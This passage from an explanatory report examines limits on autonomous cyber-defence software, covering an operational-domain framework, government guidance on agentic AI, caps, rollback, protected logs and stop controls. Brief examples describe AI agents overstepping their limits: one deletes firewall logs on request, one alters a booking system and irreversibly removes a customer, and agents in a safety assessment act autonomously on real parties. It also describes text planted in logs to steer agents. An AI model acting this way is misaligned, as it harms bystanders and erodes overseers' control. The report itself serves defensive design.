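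Exceptions are the cases that policy reserves for a person because the evidence is unclear or the action would have serious consequences. If 5% of the 1,010 daily alerts were exceptions, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about eight and a half hours, or roughly one analyst's working day. But they could arrive at any time. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least five people working 40 hours each.

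Those people would still tend to defer to the software. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the design made them think first, for instance by deciding before they saw the suggestion. Participants liked these designs less, and the extra thought takes time, which people could spare for 50 exceptions a day but not for 1,010 alerts.

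People can review decisions afterwards that the software made too fast for anyone to intervene. The workload depends on how many cases the team samples, not on how many actions the software takes. Reviewing fifty cases a day would occupy about one more analyst. A reviewer who finds that a rule wrongly blocks a supplier's ordering system can correct the rule for every later connection. If analysts judge some of the sampled cases before they see the software's decision, they stay in practice, and the team learns how often they disagree with the software.

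## Which limits reduce the harm when the software acts alone?

Supervisors who set policy before an attack have to state it precisely enough for software to follow unattended. Makers of self-driving cars face a similar task when they declare an operational design domain, the conditions under which a car may drive itself, such as on certain streets, in dry weather and below 50 km/h. Outside those conditions, the car must hand over to a person or stop safely. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts this idea to software that works to contain cyberattacks.

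### A domain with four dimensions

Under SecODD, an organisation declares which assets the software may act on, at what times, around which data, and with which actions. The researchers give this example for a company's security operations centre:

| Dimension | Within the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside live service, isolated test accounts | Accounts with power over live systems, services that customers use |
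| Times | Normal supervised operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, new releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Observing, alerting, slowing traffic, isolating one computer | Cancelling logins across a whole organisation, changing policy for several customers at once |

An action has to fit all four rows. Formally, the domain is a subset of all possible combinations of asset, time, data and action:

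ODD ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

The organisation approves each combination of action, target and circumstances, so it can let the software isolate a test computer on an ordinary afternoon but forbid the same isolation during a migration. If the software has no current information about planned changes, it is only allowed to give advice.

The domain can also widen temporarily in an emergency. The software may be allowed to isolate a live system if there is a severe sign of ransomware and fresh proof that the software involved is unaltered. This exception is risky because a convincing false alarm would also trigger it.

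An organisation can declare such a domain only if it knows what it owns. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* warns that many organisations know too little about their unmanaged devices and remote equipment, and that automation without this knowledge risks becoming "automated guesswork".

A surveillance aircraft's onboard filter could also have a domain, though Kang and colleagues do not discuss one. An air force might let the filter withhold images taken over desert in daylight, where engineers have tested it, but require it to send a fixed sample of all images taken over forests or at night. It might also forbid the filter from deleting any image during the flight.

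### Control states and the chance of an override

SecODD also defines four control states, which set how much the software may do by itself:

- In the advisory state, the software proposes an action and a person approves it.
- In the reversible automated state, it acts alone, provided that staff can undo the action within a set time. Kang and colleagues give the example of quarantining one computer.
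- In the high-impact automated state, it takes a serious action that someone authorised in advance, and a person must review the action afterwards.
- In the halt state, staff have suspended the software and cut its permissions to a minimum.

The organisation estimates the probability that a qualified person could override the software within a time limit, for each state of the system and each moment. It uses records of how quickly staff acknowledged past alerts, whether the override worked, and who was on call. Suppose the limit is ten minutes, and staff meet it in 19 of 20 drills on weekday afternoons but in only eight of 20 on Sunday nights. The probability is then about 95% on weekday afternoons and 40% on Sunday nights, although the written policy is the same. Reducing the software's authority on Sunday nights would prevent some uncorrected mistakes but weaken the defence at a time when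 attackers often prefer to strike.

The probability that someone could intervene in time doesn't account for whether they would recognise a mistake. In the simulated flight experiment, people with an automated aid rejected only about 35% of its wrong instructions. If a supervisor who is available 95% of the time does no better, they would stop about a third of the software's wrong actions.

After an incident, Kang and colleagues would use the probability to help assess the deploying organisation's responsibility. The organisation's score rises if the action lay outside the domain, an override was unlikely, or the organisation had neglected any of seven precautions, which include independent testing, protected logs and rehearsed overrides. They leave the weights to policymakers, and the score does not determine damages or give anyone legal immunity.

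### Three differences from driving

Kang and colleagues name three ways cyber defence differs from the driving case. A car does damage in one place, whereas a wrong response on a shared cloud service can affect many customers and suppliers at once. Defence software also depends on a long chain of models, plug-ins, playbooks and outside services, so investigators need to know which version of each contributed to an action. Finally, defence software faces attackers, who may target the logs and safety checks as well as the network.

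The third difference weakens the analogy most. An intruder who learns that the software gives only advice during migrations can wait for a migration, whereas rain falls regardless of how well a car's software handles it.

### A ransomware alarm that is really a migration

In the researchers' main example, staff are moving files on a critical server as part of an approved migration. The server renames large numbers of files, as ransomware often does when it encrypts them, so a defence program cuts the server off from the network, ends its users' sessions and freezes the account that a service runs under. The quarantine disrupts a service that customers use.

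The review then covers what state the software was in, whether the action fell within the domain, which party held which duty, whether the precautions were in place, and what to change. The logs, the opportunity for an override and the rollback all pass. The action fails the domain test because nobody had entered the migration window in the declared domain. Most of the responsibility falls on the organisation, which had not connected its change calendar to the software. The supplier must also examine how its detector reacts to unusual but legitimate activity.

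Kang and colleagues propose that the software drop to the advisory state whenever information about changes is missing, and that it require two independent signs of ransomware before containing a server. It should lose the authority to act alone after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical asset.

The example shows some problems with the scheme. An empty calendar can mean that nobody has planned a migration or that nobody has recorded one, and the software has to tell the two apart before it can fall back. A migration may produce both signs of ransomware, such as mass renaming and heavy disk activity, so the signs would not be independent. The classification of the response is also uncertain, because the researchers treat it as reversible but elsewhere give freezing a service account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action.

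The evaluation of SecODD applies the framework to this case and one other imagined failure, and the passes and fails illustrate the framework's logic. Nobody measured SecODD in a deployed operations centre, so there is no evidence yet that it reduces wrong blocks.

### Official advice on authority

Governments have also begun to advise organisations on how much authority to give software agents. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), mainly concerns agents built on large language models, so it doesn't address conventional filters that drop packets.

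The agencies advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system, opening a connection out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and ask.

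For actions of moderate importance, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before one of them acts. How much this helps depends on how different the agents are. If two agents each independently approve a wrong action 10% of the time, both approve it 1% of the time. Two copies of the same model that read the same misleading log might both approve it nearly 10% of the time.

A companion document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), applies more directly to network defence. According to NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber security centre, it has Canadian, British and New Zealand co-authors. The document advises organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible" and to require human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop seems to fall under both rules,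 because it is narrow and reversible but changes the state of the network. Organisations could reconcile the rules by treating advance authorisation as the approval, but the document doesn't explain this.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to start with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy gradually. But it also described agentic AI as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders.

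### Practitioners who match authority to consequence

Some practitioners also rank actions by consequence but put more weight on speed. Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent can gather evidence or isolate one computer with little or no approval, but that its authority should shrink as actions become harder to reverse, reach more systems or change who has access to what. He warned that requiring a person to approve every step brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove.

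Dash, writing for ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, would let software isolate development and test machines by itself but require a person for live systems. This is close to the official advice.

The agencies and Slankamenac differ more on how much error to accept. He suggests that leaders may tolerate some wrong actions where a process can survive an interruption, and gives one or two in 100 as an illustration. At 500 actions a day, staff would have to find five to ten mistakes and reverse them by hand. The agencies give no error rate, but ask organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

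The agencies' rule that an uncertain agent should stop and ask also conflicts with the cost calculation for blocking. Asking first makes sense before halting a factory, but it would delay useful, low-cost blocks until a person responds, even though a 1% chance of an attack can justify them. Here the practitioners' approach fits the calculation better, as long as the cost estimates are roughly right.

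### Can staff undo it, and what happens meanwhile?

The official advice, SecODD and the practitioners all use reversibility as a basis for deciding how much authority to give the software. This test is useful, but it leaves out the harm done before an action is reversed. Suppose staff take 30 minutes to notice and undo a mistaken isolation. The mistake costs $30 if it interrupts one office worker at $1 a minute, but $30,000 if it interrupts a hospital pharmacy at $1,000 a minute, even though both actions are equally reversible. An organisation should therefore multiply the cost per minute by the time needed to discover and undo the mistake, and give the software less authority when the result is higher.

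A reversible response can still be severe, as blackholing shows. At an internet exchange point, where networks exchange traffic, a network under a denial-of-service attack can ask the exchange to discard all traffic to the attacked address. This protects the rest of the network but makes the address unreachable, which is what the attacker wanted. *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021), a study of one exchange, found that victims blackholed only 3.82% of attacks. In 63% of the blackholing events, the attack traffic was below 10% of the network's connection capacity. Some of these blocks may have been excessive, though a small server behind a large connection could still have needed protection. The short delays before blackholing suggested that software had triggered it, but the study did not observe the software directly.

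Other actions cannot be reversed. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The harm was small, but a person had asked only for a booking and had not approved either change.

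### Lists of things never to block

A never-block list names computers, accounts, addresses or files that the software must leave alone, however suspicious they look. Such a list could have stopped McAfee's scanner from quarantining svchost.exe, and it can prevent an attacker from getting the software to block an important supplier.

Attackers can also exploit the list of exempt programs and servers, because the software won't respond automatically if an intruder takes one over. The list needs upkeep, since the software may wrongly block a new payroll server until someone adds it. If the software could instead act only on a list of permitted targets, it would leave the new server alone by default. This would prevent wrong blocks but leave the server without automatic protection from attack.

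Engineers should enforce the list through the software's permissions, because text that an attacker plants in a log cannot give an agent a permission that its account lacks. Slankamenac notes that an agent will probably obey a written instruction not to disable privileged accounts, but that it shouldn't have permission to disable them if the rule matters. DIGIT reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also warns against relying on prompts alone.

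Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many wrong blocks these lists prevent. An organisation could find out by recording each block that the list stopped and checking whether the target was harmless.

### Caps on the number of actions

A cap limits how many actions the software may take in a given period. Dash describes a "circuit breaker" in the system that manages accounts. If an agent tries to cancel more than a set number of accounts within a set number of minutes, the breaker returns control to people.

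Kang and colleagues also imagine a failure in which maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong, so employees' time-based login codes stop working. The software mistakes the failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and cancels logins across the whole organisation. A cap on cancellations would limit the damage to the first few accounts.

In the earlier laboratory example, one faulty pattern flags 40 interchangeable computers. A cap of three isolations an hour would reduce the loss from $1,000,000 to about $1,500 if staff corrected the pattern within the hour. But if malicious software spread to all 40 computers in ten minutes, the cap would leave 37 of them connected until a person responded. An attacker could also provoke three false isolations and begin the real intrusion once the defence software had reached the cap.

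A supplier would need its own limit across all its customers, because the caps in each organisation can add up to a large total. If a supplier's faulty pattern reaches 10,000 customers, and each has a cap of three computers, the software could still isolate 30,000.

The evidence for caps is advice and examples like these. Dash does not suggest particular numbers. A suitable cap depends on how many correct actions the software takes in its busiest hours.

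### Blocks that expire

Measurements of how internet addresses move between computers support putting a time limit on blocks. *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) followed computers for two months. More than 60% kept a single address, but some of the others changed address at regular intervals, with a median of 24 hours. The study is old, and because most computers kept one address, a 24-hour limit would lift many blocks too early.

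Public blocklists change much more slowly than that. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) gives daily update rates of 3% for Snort's list and 2% for EmergingThreats. If those figures are the share of entries replaced each day, an average entry stays on Snort's list for about 33 days and on EmergingThreats for about 50. EmergingThreats had 1,608 entries but covered 16.4 million addresses, because some entries block ranges of 65,536 addresses or more.

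Blocking an IP address may cut off few innocent websites, at least when the blocklist is carefully compiled. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) counted how many websites shared each blocked address and concluded that modern lists cause minimal collateral damage of this kind. That result doesn't cover customers or office workers who share an address when they visit websites.

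An attacker can wait out a short block, so the software can make each repeat block longer, for example ten minutes, then an hour, then a day.

### Rehearsed rollback

Rollback limits how long a mistake lasts, but only if it works. Kang and colleagues would require a rehearsed way to undo every reversible action and would suspend the software's authority if a rehearsal failed or took too long. Even after 30 successful rehearsals in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10% by the 3/*n* rule, which is weak assurance for a server that a hospital depends on.

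If a team measures recovery time from the start of the rollback, a wrong block that it discovers after two days and removes in five minutes counts as a five-minute recovery. An organisation that wants to limit harm should also measure how long it takes to discover the mistake.

Undoing one action can damage something else. If staff restore a database at 4 p.m. from a copy made at midnight, they lose 16 hours of new records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want a person to approve system restorations and data rollbacks, even when software starts the rest of the recovery.

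Past outages provide some evidence that rehearsal helps, but they do not provide a controlled comparison. Cloudflare reversed its faulty change of 5 December 2025 within 21 minutes of the alerts, whereas Microsoft's protection in July 2024 could not return all the traffic to its normal route. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much preparation affected the outcomes.

### Staged release

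In a staged release, a supplier sends an update to a small share of computers first and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had stopped after sending its faulty file to 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

Staging an update, by sending it to a few computers first, leaves the rest unprotected while they wait. Suppose a supplier serves 8.5 million computers, and one update in 1,000 crashes every computer it reaches. Suppose also that the attack the update stops would compromise one in 100,000 unprotected computers each hour. Sending updates to everyone at once causes an average of 8,500 crashes per update. Sending each one to 1% of computers and waiting six hours reduces that to 85 but allows about 500 more compromises. Staging is worthwhile unless a compromise does more than about 17 times as much harm as a crash. A fast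 attack could change this, because it would compromise far more unprotected computers each hour.

This calculation assumes that the fault appears during the first stage. A crash usually does, but a wrong judgement about a program that only a few customers use may not.

In a small natural comparison at Cloudflare in December, a change that engineers released gradually did customers no harm, while one they sent to every server at once caused an outage. There seems to be no published count of how often staged releases catch faults in defence software.

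Organisations can also restrict the software's access at first, increase it gradually and take it back after failures, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise.

### Shadow mode

Running the software in shadow mode prevents wrong blocks during the trial, but it stops no attacks, so people or older software must continue the defence.

*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) shows how to test this way on live traffic. Protective DNS services refuse to look up the addresses of websites on lists of known threats. The researchers compared several free blocklists with a week of anonymised requests from users of a research and education network in June 2025. Without cutting anyone off, they could identify which answers the lists would have removed.

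For a program that isolates computers, shadow mode makes precision fairly easy to measure, because staff need to examine only the actions the program proposed. If it proposes 300 isolations in a month and staff find all of them correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. Finding the attacks it missed would take far more work. Dash recommends comparing the software's proposals with analysts' decisions, but that measures only how often the two agree, as in the Sophos study.

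The trial also has to resemble later use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to test tools in their own environment, against malicious activity and with noisy, incomplete data, rather than rely on a vendor's demonstration. But shadow mode, like a test on recorded traffic, cannot show how anyone would have reacted to a block.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

Investigators need a record of the software's inputs, decisions and actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies therefore recommend isolating agents so they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

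For high-impact software, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel that lets records out but no commands in. They also use a hash chain, in which each record contains a short fingerprint of the one before it. Changing an old record breaks the chain, so the change is visible.

Protected logs help people find the cause of a wrong block and correct the rule behind it, though they do not prevent the block itself. The agencies warn that agents' long chains of reasoning can produce very large logs with much repetition. These logs also accumulate sensitive data, which makes them another target for attackers.

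An intact log may still be incomplete or contain false telemetry. Under Kang and colleagues' default threshold, an organisation passes the evidence test if 95% of the required records are available. If an investigation needs 20 records, the organisation can pass with one missing, and that might be the record of the command that caused the outage. Kang and colleagues have not tested the threshold against real incidents.

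### An independent stop control

A stop control lets staff halt the software when other limits fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC, in interim advice of 20 August 2026, asked organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its link to the model. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the advice followed a government-backed safety assessment in July, in which researchers found 19 instances of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations, across ten test runs.

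Kang and colleagues would require at least two independent ways to stop the software. The two must not depend on the same login service, or one fault could disable both. Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem in November 2025, when an outage made their bot rules block real visitors and also kept many customers out of the control panel.

The stop control is itself a risk, because an attacker who gains access to it can switch off the defence. It needs strong protection, but each extra approval slows staff who are trying to stop a mistake. Regular drills can measure this delay. The official advice and SecODD both call for drills, but neither provides results from any.

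Stopping the software also doesn't lift the blocks it has already imposed. If it has isolated 200 computers by mistake, they stay isolated until the blocks expire or staff release them. Staff therefore need a separate release command that works while the software is halted.
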